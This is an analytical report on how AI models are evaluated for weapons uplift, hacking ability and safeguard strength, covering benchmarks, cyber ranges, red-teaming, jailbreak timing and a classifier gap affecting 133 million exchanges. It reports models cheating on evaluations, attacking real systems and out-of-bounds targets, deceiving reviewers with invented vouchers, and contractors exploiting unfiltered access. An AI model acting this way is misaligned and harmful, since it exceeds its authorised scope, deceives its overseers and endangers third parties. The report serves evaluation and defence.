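Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of experts doing laboratory work with and without a language model. Chan and colleagues describe demonstrations in which junior researchers successfully edited genes with the help of an AI agent, but these don't show how often the same researchers would have succeeded without it. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less with experiments.

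Such a trial would be hard to run. Righetti notes that experts are harder to recruit than students, and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Researchers can check whether a student followed a known procedure correctly, but they may not know in advance what a good original design looks like. The work could also produce something dangerous, so it would need closer supervision.

### What the gap means for thresholds about novices

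Developers' thresholds for known weapons mostly concern whether a model helps people with little training to make them. The Active Site trial is the closest published test of this. Most of its participants had science or engineering backgrounds, like the people with a basic technical background in Anthropic's threshold. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the participants with backgrounds in English, philosophy and politics are a worse match, and everyone answered questions instead of making anything.

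The trial's success rates aren't estimates of how often a novice could make a weapon. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to carry out the process from start to finish. On the other hand, participants could work only 20 hours a week, couldn't study the tasks at home and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined person could continue for a year.

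The trial also doesn't settle what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. If 6.6% of people can complete the core sequence without a model, the pooled estimate implies that about 8.7% could do it with one, or about 21 more people per 1,000 who try. A developer could call this a small increase in one person's chances or a worrying number of additional people who succeed. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find, which would mean about 150 more people per 1,000.

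Results from a large laboratory trial will probably be out of date by the time they appear. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas a team of four spent more than a year on the Active Site trial. Four new leading models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to show how results from quicker tests relate to what people can do in a laboratory. Developers could then rely on the quicker tests for models released in between.

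METR's proposal depends on a company being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a trial reveals a danger after release. A company can do this with a model it runs itself, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. It can't do this once it has published a model's weights, so for those models the laboratory evidence would have to come before release.

A model can also become more helpful to novices after its release, even if the model doesn't change, because people learn to use it better and other companies build tools that make it easier to use. Two-fifths of Active Site's participants who had access to models never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. It isn't clear that uploading more pictures would have made them more successful, and in the one task where the researchers could check, it didn't. Still, a trial that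 finds little uplift may underestimate how much the same model would help novices a year later.

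## How are models tested for hacking ability?

Evaluators test hacking ability with puzzles, simulated networks, known flaws in real software, and searches for flaws that nobody has found yet. The best models now solve most of the puzzles, sometimes take over a whole simulated network, and have found new flaws in widely used software. There is much less evidence about how they would do against a network whose owners are watching for attacks.

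### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Capture-the-flag puzzles are easy to mark, since the model either finds the hidden text (the flag) or doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and working out what a program does without its source code.

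Scores have risen so fast that puzzles no longer reveal much about the best models. On OpenAI's own set, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the set as saturated. No model could complete any of AISI's hardest, expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

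A later AISI comparison put GPT-5.5 at 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6%. Mythos Preview's score differs from its earlier one by more than the 2.8-point gap between the two models, so the ranking is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is more capable.

Puzzles mostly test one skill at a time, while a real attacker may have to string together dozens of steps on many machines over days or weeks. A puzzle is also known in advance to have a solution, but someone attacking a real company may spend a month on a system with no usable flaw and has to decide when to give up.

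### Simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine the steps of an attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones (TLO), is a simulated company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. By the end of that month, GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that result and lists GPT-5.5 as finishing in 3 of 10.

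Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. A model that finishes 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even the improvement from three to six could be luck, because if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap that large in favour of the newer one would still occur nearly a fifth of the time. But luck is a less likely explanation given that the newer version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

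Completion rates can also jump when a model improves only slightly. If the 32 steps were independent and the model had one try at each, a 30% completion rate would mean a 96.3% chance of success at each step. Raising that to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. The average number of steps completed gives an earlier warning, because it rises while the completion rate is still zero.

Failed tests also need interpreting. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. But the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through to reach the industrial equipment, so AISI learned almost nothing about whether it could attack that equipment.

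### What happens when nobody is watching

AISI's ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, so it didn't have to break in. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

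A defender could change the results substantially. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a security team, which would remove the intruder. A model that never failed a step would finish undetected only 19% of the time, and one that completed 60% of undefended attempts would succeed about 12% of the time. If a model had only a 1% chance of raising the alarm at each step, it would go undetected 72% of the time. A range without defenders could give the same score to models that differ this much in how easily they are detected.

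Some evidence suggests that models are improving faster at attacking than at evading detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of only 22 short tasks, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% for evading detection. A simulated network without defenders would not have tested evasion, the one skill that barely changed.

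Undefended ranges are still useful because most of the victims in this autumn's attacks had neglected ordinary precautions, and a range like TLO imitates a neglected network reasonably well. But such a range is a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold that refers to hardened targets. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time, partly because it expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the best models.

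### Known flaws in real software

Evaluators can also test models on known flaws in real programs by restoring the vulnerable version and having the model attack it. CVE-Bench, named after the public catalogue of such flaws, does this with web applications. In CyberGym, the model gets a program's code and a description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it.

OpenAI considered CVE-Bench saturated and dropped it before testing Astra. It used several harder benchmarks instead, including the three below. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages.

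| Benchmark | Material | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, each with the patch that fixed it | Up to 16 stages of progress; running the attacker's own code earns full marks |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of Linux, each with an input that triggers it | Running the attacker's own code by means of the intended flaw; no partial credit |
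| SEC-bench Pro | 183 known flaws in the engines of two browsers | Finding the flaw and proving that it exists |

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even when OpenAI had it use the least reasoning. It could have failed some attempts and still earned this score, because it gets five attempts at each flaw and needs only one complete success for full marks. A model that succeeded on 60% of its attempts would have a 99% chance of exploiting any given flaw at least once in five tries, and about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score on all 41 flaws.

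OpenAI also suspects that training data contaminated the results. In one task, Astra couldn't build a working attack from the flaw it had been given, so it used a different V8 flaw from its training data. Either flaw would serve a real attacker, but the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can develop an attack from unfamiliar material. ExploitGym addresses this by using a second AI system to check that the model used the intended flaw.

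Automatic marking can also be too harsh. OpenAI found that the public marking software for SEC-bench Pro couldn't always identify the cause of a crash, which capped the score any model could reach. OpenAI had an AI agent investigate each crash instead, and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers.

Cheating is harder to fix. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the flag hasn't shown the skill the evaluator wanted to measure. It may have shown another skill, since much of hacking is looking for ways in that the designer overlooked. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of what the model did, which takes far longer than checking a flag.

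Building a benchmark from private material avoids contamination, but models can still saturate it. SRE-Bench has 262 puzzles based on 19 programs that its developers wrote for it. The model has to work out how each program behaves without seeing the source code. Astra fully solved 99.2% of the puzzles within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had only just added the benchmark to its tests, and a better model already has almost no room to score higher.

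### Searches for unknown flaws

The surest way to rule out that a model is relying on memory is to test it on flaws that nobody knew about when it was trained. For a fresh version of ExploitBench, OpenAI collected 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. During the test, Astra also discovered two zero-days that weren't in the collection and used them in its attacks.

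OpenAI then had Astra search a widely used browser and operating system for unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but couldn't give it any ideas. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts realised that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level.

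Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Its FrontierCyber suite sets 226 goals on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra achieved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database, a browser engine and an up-to-date phone. However, Irregular had switched off the browser protection that would normally have contained the browser attack. Neither model achieved any of the seven goals in the top "Elite" group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

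OpenAI describes the browser and operating system that Astra broke into as hardened. Both accounts can be true, because the targets were different and the industry has no agreed definition of "hardened", even though OpenAI's threshold depends on that word. The mistake over the browser's missing protections shows that even experts can misjudge how well protected a target is when they have set it up themselves.

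Irregular's results also suggest that people are bad at predicting which goals will be hard for a model. Irregular sorted the goals by expected difficulty before testing, yet Astra achieved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 14%, 15% and 17%. A developer who saw a model fail at a few supposedly easy goals would therefore have had little reason to assume that it would also fail at harder ones.

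A success in one of these searches is very strong evidence of hacking ability, because the model has broken into real software. A failure is much harder to interpret, since the target may not contain an exploitable flaw. The tests are also difficult to repeat, because the next model faces a different target once the software's maintainers fix the flaw. Testers have to keep the details secret until then, so outsiders can't check the result.

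### Tools, time and tokens

The same model can get very different scores depending on how much work evaluators let it do. They usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for its easier puzzles, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for its ranges. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100 million limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. A model that fails to finish a test may therefore be able to finish it with a higher limit.

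A low limit can also hide the rate of progress. AISI has found that raising the limits changes how fast the best models appear to be improving, possibly because older models tend to get stuck early and gain little from extra tokens, while newer ones can keep working productively for longer. An evaluator who kept last year's limit to keep comparisons fair could miss most of the improvement.

The number of attempts also matters. On ten long attack scenarios from Irregular, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and solved nine of the ten at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% on average and solved six at least once. The number solved at least once is the better guide when an attacker can keep trying without being noticed, but the average is more useful if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

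Results also depend on the level of access. OpenAI's figures for Astra in *Path to Astra* show what the model can do for users in Daybreak Blue, its restricted programme for defenders. The ordinary version refuses much of this work, so these measures of Astra's ability are a poor guide to what a member of the public could get from it.

Cost gets less attention than it deserves. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. If the same saving held in real attacks, a criminal gang could attack 30 targets for the money it now spends on 10, which could matter more to it than whether the model can solve the hardest puzzle.

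### How fast are models improving?

Evaluators keep replacing their tests, so GPT-5's 27% on puzzles and Astra's 100% on ExploitBench can't be plotted as a single trend. AISI instead estimates how long each of its short tasks would take a person, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete by itself. The length of those tasks has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the earlier trend, but in May AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

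Defenders who get early access to a new model don't have long before other models catch up. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month. AISI estimated in the summer that the best openly released models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that gap held, open models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that it can't predict from this estimate whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in capability.

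### Tests that reached real systems

Testing a model's hacking ability can itself cause harm. During internal testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data; Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI described the model as a research prototype it never meant to release, and has since deactivated it and encrypted its files. In late August, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the intrusion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

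Two outside testers, one of them AISI, had problems in the same month. AISI gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

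AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. It also found mistakes in its own setup. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the agent couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. These mistakes can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds when the instructions were correct.

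A configuration error at Irregular connected a supposedly isolated exercise to the internet. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August.

Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do have good reason to remove its safeguards, give it useful tools and set it a very hard task, but this also makes an accident more likely and more serious. Successful tests are also dangerous because they leave the tester with working attacks on software that people still use. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, including some that help to contain AI models. All but one of the flaws in the test were zero-days.

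Testers have since isolated their tests more tightly. OpenAI now runs its more capable models in isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools. Automated monitors track all of Astra's tool use, including during tests, and can alert staff who can stop it. The updated version of ExploitGym stays offline throughout each run. AISI staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. AISI is also adding monitors that can block an action as it happens, as well as checks to confirm that every task has a legitimate solution. OpenAI promised to review what it expects of outside testers, including how they handle passwords, when they should stop a test and how quickly they should report an incident.

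These precautions make tests less realistic. A model that can't download a tool may fail where a real attacker would succeed, so a lower score on a newly isolated test could be due to the isolation rather than weaker hacking ability. AISI hopes that finer control over which parts of the internet a model can reach will preserve most of the realism.

AISI avoided the problem in its next test, of Astra, by using other AI models to simulate the responses to its commands. Astra was given a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

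OpenAI's own results look much better. OpenAI placed tempting but forbidden targets around some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The two tests may measure different things. OpenAI mainly claims that Astra respects explicit restrictions, and AISI's result of 2 in 500 broadly supports that. Astra did much worse when it had to infer the rule, even though it often considered in its reasoning whether an action was allowed. Real instructions rarely list everything that is forbidden, so AISI's 12% result is hard to dismiss.

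Astra also often suspected that AISI's environment was fake, and sometimes spotted its inaccuracies. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only targets that it had correctly identified as imaginary, but AISI hasn't established whether that was the case. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly decided that parts of the real world were simulated, then acted against them.

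### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They have reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods.

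The National Security Agency (NSA) sounded more alarmed, calling the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets the companies' statement as a sign that they are continuing the research. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

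In July, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to improve attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Results like these can be harder to check than a captured flag. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code to check it. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A computer can check a formal proof of such a claim, but an expert still has to confirm that the proof is about the right statement. Outsiders can't check the December findings in either way until the companies release more.

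The developers' published thresholds did not clearly cover this kind of finding. Those listed in the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report mostly concern software flaws and attacks on particular targets. A model that discovered a mathematical weakness in a widely used cipher, and did nothing else, would not meet either of OpenAI's "critical" conditions, which require working exploits or a complete attack. Meta's threshold for zero-days concerns flaws in popular software that defenders haven't had time to patch. Anthropic's entry in the list covered sophisticated, destructive attacks that rely on zero-days, malware or network intrusions, and the company dropped cyber from its voluntary policy less than two weeks after the list came out.

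Thresholds with broader wording are better at covering attacks on encryption. Amazon's "high-value vulnerabilities" could include a weak cipher, provided that the model also automated the attack. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm from cyberattacks, whatever their method, so it could cover one that relied on broken encryption. The company would still have to estimate the harm, which is especially difficult when it is unclear who else might find the same weakness, or when.

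OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for this ability even though their thresholds didn't mention it. They said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act. They restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, but outsiders had no reason to expect those measures from the published thresholds.

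The usual assumptions about zero-days don't fit a mathematical weakness very well. Browser maintainers can often fix a flaw within days, but a weak cipher may be built into thousands of products, and each owner has to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to need several more years to move their own systems to the new encryption standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Messages intercepted before the switch will still be in the old encryption. To cover this danger, a threshold would have to account for how many systems depend on an algorithm and how long replacing it would take.

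## How does red-teaming test models and their safeguards?

Developers use the word "red-teaming" for two jobs. In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists work with a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what it could contribute to a threat scenario. In safeguard testing, people or programs try to extract help that the model should withhold, using the version the public will get. The jobs need different skills. A virologist can tell whether an answer would work in a laboratory, but may not know how to get it from a model that refuses to give it.

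### Experts with an unrestricted model

For the biological tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio a near-final version of the model and one trained not to refuse, with the classifiers switched off. SecureBio ran its fixed tests and had people examine the model's work. OpenAI has written three detailed scenarios for known weapons, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and shows them only to a few trusted outsiders. It is preparing four more for novel weapons, and held a two-day workshop with 25 virologists, synthetic biologists and other specialists to decide which bottlenecks these should cover.

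Anthropic runs some of its sessions as short projects, such as the 16-hour exercises described earlier, and has graders judge how feasible the results are.

Experts can ask follow-up questions when something looks odd, so they can find mistakes that a fixed test would miss because its designers didn't anticipate them. Anthropic's experts caught the tenfold errors in Mythos 5.1's answers this way. Experts can also see differences that a score doesn't capture. SecureBio has pointed out that two answers can both count as "not refused" even though one is much more dangerous.

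Expert sessions are hard to repeat. A different virologist, or the same one with more practice, might get a different result from the same model, so a difference between two models' results could be due to the testers.

### The layers under attack

Safeguard testers usually face several layers at once. OpenAI's are fairly typical:

- **Refusals.** OpenAI trains the model itself to decline harmful requests.
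- **Classifiers.** A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking and passes them to a slower model, which can block an answer. For higher-risk uses, another kind watches the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second check runs.
- **Account checks.** Users who repeatedly ask for worrying things may get stricter limits or lose their accounts, while vetted professionals can apply for more freedom.
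- **Monitoring.** Automated systems, and sometimes people, review suspicious accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal.

Anthropic uses similar layers of safeguards. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, the request goes to a less capable model instead.

Layers of safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose a model refuses 91.5% of attacks. If a classifier fails independently of the model and blocks 95% of the rest (an invented figure), about 0.4% of attacks get through. If the attacks that fool the model also fool the classifier, up to 8.5% do. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason, but red-teamers can only measure how independent the layers are by attacking the whole system.

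Account checks are the least tested layer, at least in public. When ordinary users ask Astra to write a demonstration exploit, it completes 2.4% of requests, compared with 92% for members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders. A stolen Daybreak Blue account could be more useful to an attacker than many jailbreaks. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on extra account security, but it publishes no figure for how often its account checks stop anyone.

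### What a refusal rate means

The simplest measure is the share of attacks that a model refuses. OpenAI tests its models, without classifiers, on a fixed set of attacks that other AI models wrote.

| Attacks refused | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement is real but smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI had the attackers look for prompts that beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Astra's own scores are more informative because half the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training.

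Even a high refusal rate may not stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten attempts against a model that refuses 91.5% of the time would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. At a refusal rate of 98.2%, the chance falls to 17%. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which the attacker adapts over a conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt.

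A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so testers also have to measure how often it refuses harmless ones. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Because harmful requests are rare, most refusals could be mistakes. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and these rates held in ordinary use, Astra would refuse nearly 570 harmless requests for every harmful one it refused. The true ratio is probably lower, since most everyday questions are easier to classify than test questions.

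Safeguards keep changing after release because of pressure to reduce such mistakes. Fable 5 launched in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous content. Outsiders who attacked the old classifier in June would have to start their testing again on the new one.

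### How many hours does it take?

Government testers often report how long a skilled team needs to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests. A universal jailbreak matters more than a single success because OpenAI and Anthropic both expect that someone making a weapon would need help repeatedly.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that his team at AISI had jailbroken every leading system it tested. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, presumably because developers had worked harder on biology. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to engineering effort.

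AISI's testers are specialists, and a novice would probably need far longer than seven hours to find the jailbreak. But an attacker could also use a jailbreak that someone else has published.

More recent results are in the same range. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI acknowledged that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, and AISI expected to find similar ones.

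Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, so testers also need to check whether the jailbroken model still works properly. OpenAI first checks how many kinds of forbidden request a jailbreak unlocks. For cyber, it then runs the jailbroken model on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known software flaws, to measure how much ability the model has lost.

### Which jailbreaks matter?

In June 2026, Anthropic took two of its models offline because of a disagreement about one jailbreak. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed within days to have broken the model's safeguards, which Anthropic denied. Separately, Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic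 couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

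Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. The draft, which Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned, has five levels, from "informational" to "critical", and four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
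- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion is rated informational, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

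This is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but like capability thresholds that compare a model with today's tools, it can miss a series of small increases. The draft does allow a company to raise a score that seems too low, but it forbids lowering scores.

### Who does the attacking?

OpenAI relies heavily on automated attackers, including one called GPT-Red. One measured part of its testing of Astra used about 200,000 hours of high-end chip time just to run the model under attack. Many of OpenAI's internal attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards follow, which a real attacker couldn't. The internal attackers found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. It also retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds and found no significant loss of protection.

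OpenAI then had four private firms attack Astra. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for breadth and retained ability. AISI had succeeded in every round before GPT-5.6, so Astra may be much harder to break, or AISI may be better at breaking models than the four firms. Having AISI attack Astra's safeguards for a similar number of hours would help to distinguish between these explanations.

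Both companies also invite the public to look for flaws. OpenAI opened a bounty for universal jailbreaks alongside GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Anthropic has used bounties to test its biological classifiers and now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

Anthropic wants its internal team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty hunters combined. That target may be too easy, because AISI seems to find new jailbreaks much more successfully than Anthropic's other channels, as Zvi Mowshowitz noticed in the company's August 2026 Risk Report. The team could outperform the bounty hunters and still miss jailbreaks that AISI finds.

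Google DeepMind is harder to assess because there is little public detail about who attacked its safeguards in late 2026 or how long the safeguards held. Google is, however, helping to draft the severity scale.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The company has since promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its engineers on hand during the tests.

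### What outsiders can see and say

Outside testers get more access than customers do. The four firms that tested OpenAI's safeguards could see which layer had blocked each attempt, so they could work on one layer at a time. Their failure to find a serious jailbreak is therefore more reassuring than it would be if they had used the ordinary product.

Testers who measure hacking ability get models with weaker safeguards. This became a problem in July 2026, when Claude models broke into real systems from an outside tester's environment. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions under which it resumed them. Most of these conditions resemble AISI's new precautions, but Anthropic also wants testers to begin by having the model try to escape its sealed environment under close supervision.

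Testers' right to publish their findings varies. AISI publishes some findings about named models under its own name, including unflattering ones about Astra's unauthorised attacks. OpenAI published the four firms' findings in its system card without naming the firms. It keeps its full report on Astra's safeguards private because parts of it might help attackers.

Secrecy about methods is sensible, particularly before a developer has fixed the flaw. The New York Times reporter who watched AISI extract a dangerous recipe from one system agreed not to name the system. But testers could usually publish how many hours they spent and how severe their findings were without revealing their methods.

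METR (2026) is a good example of how to publish an external review, although it covered automated AI research, not safeguards. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, then wrote a second review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. It published both, with an appendix explaining the differences.

### 133 million exchanges without a filter

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers hadn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, so they couldn't have blocked harmful requests there. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access, most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and together they generated around 133 million exchanges.

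The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic admits that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

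To find out whether anybody had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors wrote. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them and red-teaming for another 378. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random ones from the red-teaming group, and found no clear misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

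This evidence is decent but limited. It depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations. Even if a random sample of 30 found nothing worrying, up to about a tenth of the 378 could still be worrying. A red-teaming job would also have been good cover for a real attacker.

Better jailbreak testing wouldn't have found the gap, because the classifier is switched on in the public product that testers attack. If a classifier stops 99% of the harmful requests it sees, but 5% of harmful requests take a route where it is switched off, about 6% get through. Cutting its miss rate tenfold would only reduce that to about 5%, while closing the route would reduce it to 1%. With real attackers, the share getting through would be higher, because anyone who discovered the unprotected route would use it every time.

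Two much simpler tests might have worked. Anthropic could have taken a request that should always trigger the classifier, sent it through every route into its models, and checked that it was blocked each time. It could also have compared the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers examined. These tests require no jailbreaking skill, but they do require a complete list of routes, and Anthropic admits that its February report hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

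Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also thinks other gaps of this kind are now more likely. A few contractors had already exploited a second gap on the same platforms to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the gap from an outside tip and closed it the same day.

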